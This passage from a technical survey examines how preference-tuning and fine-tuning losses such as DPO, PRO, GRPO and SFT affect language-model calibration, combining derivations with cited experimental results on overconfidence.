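The theorem also changes, because the weights can differ between questions on which the policy is equally confident. Suppose the policy gives A 64% on two equally common types of question. A is right on 80% of the first type and 40% of the second, or 60% overall. If the reference gave A 50% on the first type and 90% on the second, errors on the first type get a weight of 0.53 and errors on the second get 0.35. The upward push from the first type then cancels the downward push from the second, so no reweighting by the policy's confidence lowers the loss, even though the policy is overconfident by 4 points. Cross-entropy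 would weight both types equally and move the policy to 60%. The guarantee returns if the reweighting may also depend on the reference's confidence, but that correction is harder to learn.

All of this is derived from the loss rather than measured in a trained model, but an early experiment shows that the weights matter for training. *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models* (Mnih and Teh, 2012) derives the same error signal for several noise samples per human example, which bring the weights closer to 1. Mnih and Teh trained a small model to predict words and measured its perplexity, the exponential of its cross-entropy per word, on new text. Perplexity was 192.5 with one noise sample per word and 163.1 with 25, compared with 163.5 for ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

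The choice of noise mattered too. When noise words were drawn uniformly instead of by their frequency in the text, perplexity with one sample rose to 291.0, even though every version had the same theoretical optimum.

### One label for each pair

The calculations so far use expected losses, as if many people had judged each example, but preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair. If judges would split 60/40 between two responses, the expected DPO loss has its minimum at a finite gap between the log ratios. With only one judgement, the observed split is 100/0, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

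The push weakens very slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, it falls to a fifth of its initial strength only after the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 9¹⁰ (about 3.5 billion). IPO avoids the endless push by setting a fixed target for the gap between the two responses.

Statisticians call data separable if a classifier can get every training label right. The logistic loss then has no finite minimum. Whether preference data are separable depends on what the policy can distinguish. If it can't distinguish one 60/40 question from another, 600 judgements for A and 400 for B act like repeated judgements of the same question, and the loss is lowest at the correct odds. A large network that trains on the same prompts several times may instead memorise which answer won on each, and it can then lower its training loss by becoming certain about every pair.

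Cross-entropy training on demonstrations has the same weakness when there is one response per prompt. Błasiok and colleagues use this weakness to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets perfectly, so a low training loss was a poor guide to the loss on new images. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

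Stopping DPO when its loss on new comparisons starts to rise would protect its predictions of judges' choices in the same way. It wouldn't protect the probabilities the model assigns to answers, because the loss on comparisons leaves much about them undetermined.

### Differences do not fix absolute probabilities

DPO's loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' log ratios. If the policy gives A 60% and B 40%, its loss on that pair is the same as if it gave A 6%, B 4% and some third response 90%. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. If the comparisons connected every possible response, the differences would determine all the probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1. But a typical dataset has only two of the very many possible responses to each prompt,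 so the rest of the probability can go to responses that no judge has compared.

Their explanation starts by splitting the loss. Suppose a share s of judges prefers y to y′, let t be β times the difference between the two log ratios, and write ℓ for the logistic loss. Because ℓ(−t) − ℓ(t) = t, the expected loss is

s × ℓ(t) + (1 − s) × ℓ(−t) = −(s − ½) × t + ½ × [ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t)].

The first part rewards a wider gap in favour of the preferred response. Averaged over all pairs, it becomes −β times the average of

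[win rate of y − ½] × log π(y),

so it acts on the absolute probability of each response. The second part is lowest at t = 0, where the policy's odds match the reference's, and it doesn't depend on the judges at all. It works as a regulariser, a term that holds the policy near its starting point.

Standard DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled pairs, even though the regulariser needs no labels. Guo and colleagues identify this as the cause of the underdetermination. They prove that if the regulariser covers all responses and an optimum exists, all responses without labels end with the same ratio of model probability to reference probability. Responses with above-average scores end with a higher ratio, and those with below-average scores end with a lower one.

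Covering all responses is impossible in practice, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) groups the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. At the optimum, the loss fixes the group's total probability but not how that probability is divided among the responses in it. If the labelled responses to a question leave out a plausible answer, PRO doesn't protect that answer's individual probability.

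PRO also addresses the missing minimum by multiplying the regulariser by a coefficient α. An optimum exists whenever α is large enough. In the pairwise version, the regulariser gives a share η of its weight to labelled responses, and α = 1/η² is enough. The loss is then equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response.

That makes the confidence finite but not calibrated. For one pair with one judgement and β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 2.9 at η = 0.5 and by 14 at η = 0.9. The trainer's choice of η determines the result, and the single judgement contains no information about which figure is right.

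Guo and colleagues tested PRO by tuning Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on a dataset of dialogues and measuring response quality and length. With DPO, responses became much longer during training and won less often against the dataset's preferred responses. PRO kept length and win rate close to their first measured values, and the probability of preferred responses rose. KTO doesn't use differences within pairs, but its responses still grew from 114 to 236 tokens, so underdetermination can't be the only cause of such drift.

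The strength of the regulariser mattered most when feedback was scarce. With 99% of the positive examples discarded, PRO won 5.6% of comparisons at α = 2.5 and 57.2% at α = 17.5. These results suggest that PRO prevents the policy from drifting into strange responses, but they don't show whether the policy's confidence matches its accuracy.

### When preferred responses lose probability

Underdetermination allows a preferred response to lose probability, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This happens often because the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses overlap, according to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Two responses to one prompt often have much in common, so a change to the network that lowers the probability of the rejected response tends to lower that of the preferred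 one too.

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Every loss in this family moves the network along

d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l,

where the numbers d_w and d_l are the strengths of the two pushes. For a small step, the log-probability of the preferred response changes at the rate

d_w × ‖g_w‖² − d_l × (g_w · g_l).

The first term raises it and the second, when the gradients point in similar directions, lowers it. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients and n the length of g_l divided by the length of g_w. If ρ is positive, the preferred response holds steady or rises while the rejected one holds steady or falls exactly when

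ρ × n ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ n/ρ.

This range is the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below the band and gain probability above it. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar.

DPO always has d_w = d_l, so its ratio d_w/d_l is 1. If ρ is 0.6 and the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the preferred response's, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, and DPO falls below it. The preferred response's log-probability then falls by 0.2 nats for every 2.8 nats that the rejected response's falls. The loss still decreases because the gap between the two widens. Self-play fine-tuning uses the same paired formula, so demonstrations can also lose probability.

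The unpaired logistic loss has separate strengths, and its push against a rejected response fades as that response becomes less likely. In the same example, its ratio also starts at 1 and is 1.95, inside the band, once the rejected response has lost 1 nat and the preferred one 0.1. In Chen, Wu and colleagues' training runs with Mistral-7B, the loss also stayed inside the band and close to its centre. Separate strengths aren't always enough, since direct density ratio optimisation has them too and left the band in their runs on Pythia-2.8B.

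When training lowers the probability of one answer, the others gain it, which can make the policy overconfident in them. Suppose a policy gives A 70%, B 20% and C 10%, and training lowers only the score of C. The softmax divides the probability C loses between A and B in proportion to their current probabilities. If C falls to zero, A rises to 78%, even though A appeared in no comparison. If C was right 10% of the time, the policy is now overconfident in A.

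To fix this, Chen, Wu and colleagues propose rescaling the two gradients during training so that their ratio is n, the centre of the band. They call this reward calibration, but it balances gradients and doesn't compare probabilities with accuracy. It can also move a correct optimum. In the 60/40 question with an even reference, doubling the gradient from human responses in the unpaired loss shifts the minimum from 60% to 58%.

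Rescaling helped most where training had gone badly wrong. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 24.3% to 36.4% for DPO and from 16.5% to 36.3% for direct density ratio optimisation. Before rescaling, both had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about the same as guessing. For methods that were already working, the average changed by less than half a point. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.5 points and the unpaired logistic loss gained 1.3. The band therefore looks useful for preventing failed runs, but its effect on calibration has not been tested.

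### Long responses flatten the loss

The log ratios in these losses are summed over all the tokens in a response, so they can reach 30 nats on a response of a few hundred tokens. At β = 1, a logit of 30 corresponds to an error probability of about 10⁻¹³, and the sigmoid is almost flat there.

A difference in style can therefore make the classifier loss almost insensitive to errors in the answers. Suppose the policy has learned the style of human responses so well that its log ratio is about 30 on human responses and −30 on samples from the reference model. Its probability for A in the 60/40 question changes that log ratio by only a nat or two. If that probability moves from 60% to 90%, cross-entropy rises by 0.31 nats, but the classifier loss rises by only about 10⁻¹³. The classifier loss is still lowest at 60%, but it is almost flat between 60% and 90%, so training barely corrects the error.

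*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for two bell curves of equal width whose centres are R apart. The loss starts at log 2 and its minimum is about exp(−R²/8), which is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁶ when R is 10. The loss is so flat around the minimum that the number of steps gradient descent needs, with standard step sizes, grows exponentially with R. More data wouldn't help, since the proof already uses the exact expected loss.

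One proposed remedy for slow convergence is to rescale every gradient to the same length and replace the logistic loss with an exponential one. For a broad class of distributions, the number of steps then grows only polynomially. Language-model optimisers already rescale gradients, so the slowdown may be milder when training them. But rescaling also amplifies the noise from random sampling, which can swamp the small gradient signal.

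Other losses don't necessarily avoid the problem. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) that a least-squares loss also saturated. Many settings of their model had nearly the same loss, and the setting that best fit 10,000 samples was far from the true one. They inserted a chain of intermediate distributions between the two being compared, estimated the ratio at each small step and combined the results. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that, for ten-dimensional Gaussians, the loss becomes flatter around its optimum as the difference between their widths grows.

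Trainers of language models usually lower β instead. At β = 0.1, a log ratio of 30 becomes a logit of 3, and about 5% of the maximum push remains. But this also moves the optimum, as it does in self-play fine-tuning. With long responses, a trainer may therefore have to choose between a gradient that is almost zero and one that leads to the wrong probabilities. Updating the reference model to match the current model often helps, because the log ratios start again from zero and β can stay at 1.

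## What happens to calibration after preference tuning?

Preference tuning usually leaves a language model overconfident. Base models, trained only with cross-entropy, tend to be well calibrated on short answers. Their tuned versions often assign near-certain probabilities to wrong answers. DPO can produce this effect, but so can reinforcement learning that involves no classifier. The chat format and the definition of confidence also explain a good part of the differences researchers report.

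The best-known early measurement is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the tuned model 0.074. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of its tuning, so the figures can't show which stage made calibration worse. Later releases did not include such measurements, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, so evidence on newer models comes mainly from outside researchers who test open models.

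### Base models and their tuned versions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran one of the widest comparisons, with more than 650 evaluations. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models). Each prompt included five examples and an instruction to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers measured semantic confidence with 50 responses per question.

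Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The tuned models were miscalibrated in many settings, usually because they were overconfident. On competition mathematics, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a smoothed calibration error of at most 0.03 in both short answer styles. The tuned version's error was at least 0.15 in every style and reached 0.95 in one.

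Much of that last error, 0.95, comes from the model's failure at the task. A model that puts all its probability on one answer has a calibration error equal to the share of questions it gets wrong, which is the largest error an overconfident model can have at that accuracy. An error of 0.95 therefore implies that about 95% of the answers were wrong.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used a measure of confidence that required less computation: the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the model's most likely response. They compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers entities of varying fame. ECE was between 0.017 and 0.097 for the base models and between 0.262 and 0.400 for the tuned ones. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common,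 rising from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B.

The tuned models were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, which raises the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. But in all five pairs, the drop in accuracy is at most about 40% as large as the rise in ECE, so most of the rise must come from higher confidence.

Repeated sampling would not have exposed many of these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new responses to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors recurred with the same false answer. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers vary. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models. Guessing gives 0.5, so the variation in a tuned model's answers was almost no help in telling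 which were right.

### Three models from one lineage

A released chat model differs from its base version in several ways at once, because developers usually combine demonstrations, preference data and reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed the comparison to the base model Mistral-7B and two versions of it from the Zephyr project, one trained with SFT and the other with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

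This fits what the losses reward. Correcting a mismatch between a policy's confidence and its accuracy lowers cross-entropy but doesn't necessarily lower DPO's loss. However, the comparison measures the effect of the whole last stage of training, not the loss alone, because the DPO stage also added further training and new data (chat responses ranked by GPT-4). A fuller test would include a fourth model, trained with cross-entropy on only the preferred responses. If that model stayed calibrated, the data could be ruled out as the cause of the miscalibration.

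Huang and colleagues followed another lineage, based on Llama-3.1-8B, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and attribute part of the calibration damage to SFT. In their account, SFT narrows the model's distribution over the first token of the answer. Preference tuning then widens the gap between the scores of the leading token and its alternatives, which makes the model nearly certain of wrong answers.

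They also changed the loss itself, capping how far training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected responses in DPO runs with several passes over the data. The cap removed up to 35.3% of the confident errors that standard DPO produced on Mistral-7B. This is better evidence against the loss than a comparison of released models, because the capped and standard versions differ only in the objective. The evidence applies to prolonged training, where the logistic loss keeps widening the gap on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. It is weaker for a single pass over good data, because the cap is inactive during ordinary training on well-supported preferences.

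### The same data under three losses

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained three copies of one tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 1,600 steps on the same examples. They used SFT for the first copy, DPO for the second, and reinforcement learning for the third, using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

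Their measure of confidence depends on the task. For four classification tasks, it is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of the permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, the model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is correct. Its confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training data included examples of these self-assessments.

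| Model | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC | ECE as a share of the error rate (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 91% |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 20% |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 96% |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 95% |

By ECE alone, all three methods improved calibration. The last column, calculated from the results for the four classification tasks, would be 100% for a model that was completely certain of every answer. GRPO and DPO moved the model slightly closer to 100%, but their ECE fell because they reduced the number of wrong answers. Xie and colleagues give the same explanation. They also make the stronger claim that both methods made the model's confidence less reliable. DPO's AUROC supports this claim, but GRPO's barely changed.

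Each model's answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups. In the second-lowest group, the DPO model's average confidence was 100% to three decimal places, but 76% of its answers were right. In the SFT model's second-lowest group, average confidence was 75.5% and accuracy was 75%.

Self-assessment on TriviaQA gives an unusually direct test of the theory, because there are only two verdicts and every training example is labelled with the right one. Cross-entropy should teach the model to say "Yes" with a probability equal to the chance that its answer is right. The GRPO reward is the linear score, so the best policy always says "Yes" if that chance is above 50% and always says "No" if it is below. DPO's optimum should be almost as extreme. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.05, which raises the preference odds to the power of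 20. If the answer is right 60% of the time and the reference model is undecided, the best policy says "Yes" with a probability of 99.97%.

The fifth and sixth of the ten groups lie on either side of 50% accuracy, where the predictions differ most.

| Model | Fifth group: accuracy | Fifth group: confidence | Sixth group: accuracy | Sixth group: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
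| After SFT | 44% | 46% | 64% | 64% |
| After GRPO | 44% | 1% | 67% | 96% |
| After DPO | 42% | 29% | 62% | 100% |

The results are close to what the scoring rules predict. SFT produced graded confidence, while GRPO and DPO produced confidence that jumped from low to high near 50%. This jump causes both underconfidence and overconfidence. In the four lowest groups, the DPO model's confidence rounded to zero, although 14% to 27% of those answers were right.

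Several features of the experiment limit what it shows about DPO in other settings. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly overconfident, so the results show that SFT repaired its calibration and DPO failed to, but not what DPO would do to a calibrated model. DPO's optimum also inherits the reference model's odds, which is a disadvantage when the reference is overconfident. For the mathematics and trivia answers themselves, the rejected response in each DPO pair was an empty string, so the pairs gave no information about which of two real answers is better. The test questions also came from the same seven tasks as the training data, and the SFT model may be less well calibrated on other subjects.

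### Figures for KTO and IPO that rest on outside graders

In one set of results, preference tuning seems to improve calibration slightly. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of DPO that also rewards well-structured reasoning and gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. The paper tests it on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against several other methods, including KTO and IPO.

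| Method | ECE | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.112 | 52.3% |
| DPO | 0.101 | 58.7% |
| IPO | 0.102 | 58.9% |
| KTO | 0.104 | 58.7% |
| TUR-DPO | 0.087 | 62.8% |

The average Brier score also fell, from 0.211 for SFT to 0.198 for DPO and 0.189 for TUR-DPO. However, Abas and colleagues took the confidence values from a verifier's probabilities for individual claims, together with judges' confidence where they had it, rather than from the tuned model's own probabilities. The scores therefore measure how well outside graders' confidence matches the quality of each model's answers. A DPO policy could put all its probability on one answer to every question without changing these scores.

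This matters most for KTO, whose optimal policy always gives the more likely answer, whereas DPO's can still give the less likely answer some probability. A difference of 0.003 in graders' calibration can't show whether KTO makes a policy more overconfident than DPO does.

For DPO, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.8 points where confidence was below 50% and 9.2 points where it was above 90%. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, the gaps were 1.6 and 7.9 points. Even DPO's largest gap is smaller than its overall ECE of 10.1 points, so this breakdown by confidence level must use different bins or weights from the overall figure. The safest conclusion is that the graders' confidence was least reliable when it was highest, for every method.

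### Overconfidence without a classifier

If the classifier form of the loss were the main cause of lost calibration, models trained by other means should stay calibrated. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, for example, a program verifies the final answer, so the method needs no preference pairs and trains no classifier.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE based on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. As in the experiments on Qwen3-4B, ECE fell because accuracy rose, even though the model became more certain.

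They report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, to separate the two effects. PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, PCE cannot exceed ECE, so the reported figure is probably averaged over only the overconfident bins. PCE also rose on three sets of programming problems, for example from 0.478 to 0.522 on LiveCodeBench v5.

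The result depends on how the model expresses its confidence. When the model stated its confidence as a number, PCE on the mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.426 to 0.363 during training, so the evidence that GRPO increases overconfidence there is limited to token probabilities. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than guessing, for stated confidence.

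*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of ranking ability in Qwen2.5-Math models. The researchers compared right and wrong responses to the same question and measured how often the right one had lower perplexity, meaning that the model gave its tokens higher probability on average. This share fell steadily as GRPO training raised accuracy. It also fell under GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens.

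They trace the problem to the shape of the objective. For two responses with rewards R₁ and R₂, the GRPO update follows the gradient of

(R₁ − R₂) × (s₁ − s₂),

where s is a response's average log-probability per token. If the first response is right and the second is wrong, this is simply s₁ − s₂. Training gains as much from widening the gap on a pair that the model already ranks correctly as from reversing a pair that it ranks wrongly. A logistic loss on the same gap would push hardest on the wrongly ranked pairs. The linear form has no such preference, and in practice GRPO sharpens the distribution on easy questions, so the perplexity of right and wrong responses falls together.

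So the classifier form of the loss is not necessary for overconfidence, and on this analysis a logistic loss between right and wrong responses would rank them better than the plain reward does. Neither DPO at small β nor reinforcement learning on correctness has its optimum at the true frequencies of the answers. Both keep rewarding the policy for moving probability to the better answer long after it has passed the calibrated point.

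### Can base models be calibrated and have an ECE above 0.3?

Ma, Wen and colleagues also report that, before their own training, every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics contest. They call these models "base models", so the result seems to contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated, even on competition mathematics.

Part of the conflict comes from terminology. Nakkiran and colleagues use "base" for models that have had only pretraining. The other group's baseline, Qwen3-8B, is a chat model with its reasoning mode switched off, and Xie and colleagues note that Qwen3 models have already been through GRPO as their last training stage. An ECE above 0.3 for such a model is further evidence that tuned models are overconfident.

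The measures also differ so much that one model could look overconfident under one and underconfident under the other. Suppose that on every problem, 60% of a model's sampled step-by-step solutions reach the right answer and the rest scatter over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then almost always right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%, so the model is underconfident by about 40 points. If confidence is instead the average probability per token in a single solution, and that average is 98%, the model is overconfident by 38 points, because only 60% of single solutions are right.

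An average probability of 98% per token over 300 tokens corresponds to a probability of 0.2% for that exact text, and a solution with a different answer may have just as high an average. The average therefore doesn't show how likely the answer is to be right, or even whether the model would usually produce it. Wang, Lou and colleagues avoid ECE for this reason, arguing that perplexity can't be compared directly with a probability of being correct.

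The formula in Ma, Wen and colleagues multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, without averaging. An average confidence of 0.88 would be very high for such a product on a long solution, since 1,000 tokens at 99.9% each multiply to 37%. Their figures therefore look more like per-token averages. ECE also differs greatly depending on whether confidence is taken from token probabilities or stated by the model. On the 2023 AMC problems, Qwen3-8B's ECE before GRPO was 0.204 with token probabilities and 0.370 with stated confidence.

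Step-by-step reasoning disturbs calibration even without preference tuning. In the tests with 50 samples, base models were underconfident on both mathematics datasets when they reasoned before answering, but calibrated when they answered immediately. Tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. These results agree with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which requires for calibration that a model can predict its distribution of final answers before it starts to write. Comparing a base model's short answers with a tuned model's long solutions would therefore mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of tuning.

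### How much comes from the chat format?

Tuned models normally receive a prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Base models receive plain text to continue. To separate the effect of the template from the effect of changes in the model's weights, Huang and colleagues also gave tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models. They counted the wrong answers that had a confidence of at least 95%.

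| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Share of the increase left without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

The tuned weights clearly matter, since confident errors remained 4 to 14 times as common without the template. Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence. But for Llama and Qwen, removing the template eliminated between two-thirds and 85% of the increase (last column, calculated from their counts), which doesn't support that conclusion.

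Some of the chat template's effect may come from how confidence is measured. A geometric mean over tokens rises when a reply contains many predictable words. If the model gives a one-token answer with a probability of 50%, its measured confidence is 50%. If it puts that token in an eight-token sentence and gives each of the other tokens 99%, its measured confidence rises to 91%, although the answer token still has a probability of 50%. A template that encourages full sentences would produce this increase. Measuring how much the meaning varies across sampled replies avoids the problem.

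The format can also affect a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This could inflate self-assessments such as the "Yes" and "No" verdicts on TriviaQA, where the model judges its own answer.

### Does a larger β prevent the damage?

In theory, β should strongly affect how confident a DPO-trained model is. On the 60/40 question with a 50/50 reference model, raising β from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the optimal policy's confidence from 99.97% to 88%.

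Actual training may not follow this prediction, for at least two reasons. When each pair has only one judgement, the data contain no 60/40 splits for a large model to learn, so the loss rewards certainty at every β. Training also stops well before the optimum, and β affects how far it gets. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β changes the effective size of each training step as well as the optimum. At a fixed learning rate, the policy hardly moves from the reference when β is very small, moves furthest at an intermediate value, and moves less again at larger ones. Runs with almost identical loss curves can differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference.

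A sweep that varies β and holds the learning rate constant changes both the optimum and how far the policy moves toward it. A policy trained with a tiny β may look well calibrated because it has barely moved from a calibrated reference, even though its optimum is extreme. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each β, or compare policies at the same distance from the reference.

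The choice of preference data may matter more than β. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO sweep on a classification task where people often disagree. At β = 0.1, training on individual preferences alone led to 93.9% disagreement and a calibration error of 18.7%. Raising β to 0.5 reduced disagreement to 72.5% and slightly improved accuracy. Adding preference pairs shared by the whole team reduced disagreement to 34.5%. The sweep tracks disagreement rather than calibration error, so it shows that a higher β, which pulls the model more strongly towards the reference, limits overshoot on this task, but not that it restores calibration.

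### Findings that point the other way

In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) tested whether tuning harms calibration as generally as earlier studies had suggested. They compared base and tuned versions of open models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on multiple-choice tasks. ECE fell after tuning in some cases, including OLMo-7B on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

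Static calibration error (SCE) checks the probabilities of all the answer options, while expected calibration error (ECE) checks only that of the chosen one. Where ECE had improved, SCE rose or barely changed. This can happen when a model has about the right confidence in its chosen answer but divides the remaining probability badly among the others.

The effect of tuning also depended on how Oh and Hwang extracted confidence. When they scored each option by the least likely token in its text, SCE fell by about 6% for Mistral-7B and by 1% to 3% for Llama-3-8B on both HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. When they used the probability of the option's letter, SCE rose for every model on every task. They consider this last combination the strictest test and conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration.

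That conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence. They focused on SCE after seeing that it rose more consistently than ECE, and their other ways of extracting confidence still produced exceptions. There is a good reason to use the letter method, since it removes the effects of wording and length, but a user who reads only the chosen answer may care more about ECE.

Some models consistently lost more calibration than others. Under the letter method, OLMo-7B had the largest relative rise in SCE on every task and Qwen2-72B had the smallest, with the other models in nearly the same order across tasks. Because the architectures were similar, Oh and Hwang attribute the differences mainly to the data and algorithms each developer used for tuning.

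## What happens to calibration after tuning on demonstrations?

Supervised fine-tuning can improve a model's calibration or damage it. Cross-entropy, averaged over the whole target distribution, is lowest when the model's probabilities are correct, but a small set of demonstrations is a poor substitute for that distribution, especially if the model trains on it several times. Training a model as a classifier on the same demonstrations, as SPIN and its close relatives do, has raised benchmark scores, but there seems to be no published test of how these methods affect calibration.

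### How a proper loss can still teach overconfidence

Suppose a trainer has only ten demonstrations of the 60/40 question. About one such set in six will contain at least eight A responses, and another one in six will contain at most four. A policy that fits the set exactly would give A a probability of at least 80% in the first case and at most 40% in the second. With 1,000 demonstrations, the share of A responses is within 3 points of 60% about 95% of the time.

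Repeated passes cause a different problem. Most datasets have only one response per prompt, and the policy can memorise it, just as it can memorise single preference judgements. Suppose that, for every new question, it then gives 99% probability to the answer it memorised for the most similar question. If the similarity doesn't help predict the answer, the memorised answer is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The expected log loss on new questions is 2.22 nats, compared with 0.673 for a policy that gives A 60%.

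When demonstrators know more than the model, training rewards memorisation more. The optimum on new questions is still 60/40, but the policy can reduce the remaining loss of 0.673 nats only by memorising. Writers who know the answer also have no reason to express doubt, so a policy that copies them perfectly answers A or B without hedging every time. A user would have to ask the same question repeatedly to discover the 60/40 split.

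### Confidence after fine-tuning

SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B's calibration in the three-way comparison with DPO and GRPO, and the SFT version of Mistral-7B was better calibrated than the DPO version. Results from small datasets are less favourable.

Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on five tasks, with 32 to 2,464 examples. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. In most cases, SFT greatly reduced both the error rate on new examples and the cross-entropy, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are. Stopping earlier or penalising very uneven probabilities lowered the cross-entropy further, but didn't reduce the error rate and often raised it slightly.

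Estienne and colleagues attribute this miscalibration to overfitting. A model trained with cross-entropy is well calibrated on its training examples, so the miscalibration appears only on new ones. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) also describes overfitting and confident wrong answers as frequent results of fine-tuning on reasoning and multiple-choice tasks.

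*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 confidence scores for generated text before and after SFT, using six models on translation, question answering and mathematics. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining outputs improves as the least confident ones are discarded. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one 0. The ratio tests how well confidence ranks outputs, but not whether 70% confidence means 70% accuracy. It fell in 112 of 216 comparisons and rose in 104, and it could drop by as much as 0.29 from one pass over the data to the next.

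The near-even split may be due in large part to how the scores were coded. For one model on question answering, the ratio rose by 0.626 when confidence was measured by average token probability and fell by 0.638 when it was measured by average token entropy. High entropy means low confidence, so ranking by entropy without first reversing the scores would produce opposite results like these. Most of the results follow this pattern. With token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

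An untuned model's confidence may mean little as a baseline, because the model often doesn't attempt the task. When the paper instead compares the first pass with the last, the ratio still falls in 110 cases, but only two of the declines are statistically significant.

Comparisons of released models are also mixed. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tests how well models sort users' requests into categories, ECE was higher for the instruction-tuned version in five of eight pairs and lower in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, where it fell from 0.220 to 0.085. As with other released models, these figures can't isolate the effect of demonstrations.

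### Likelihood and diversity

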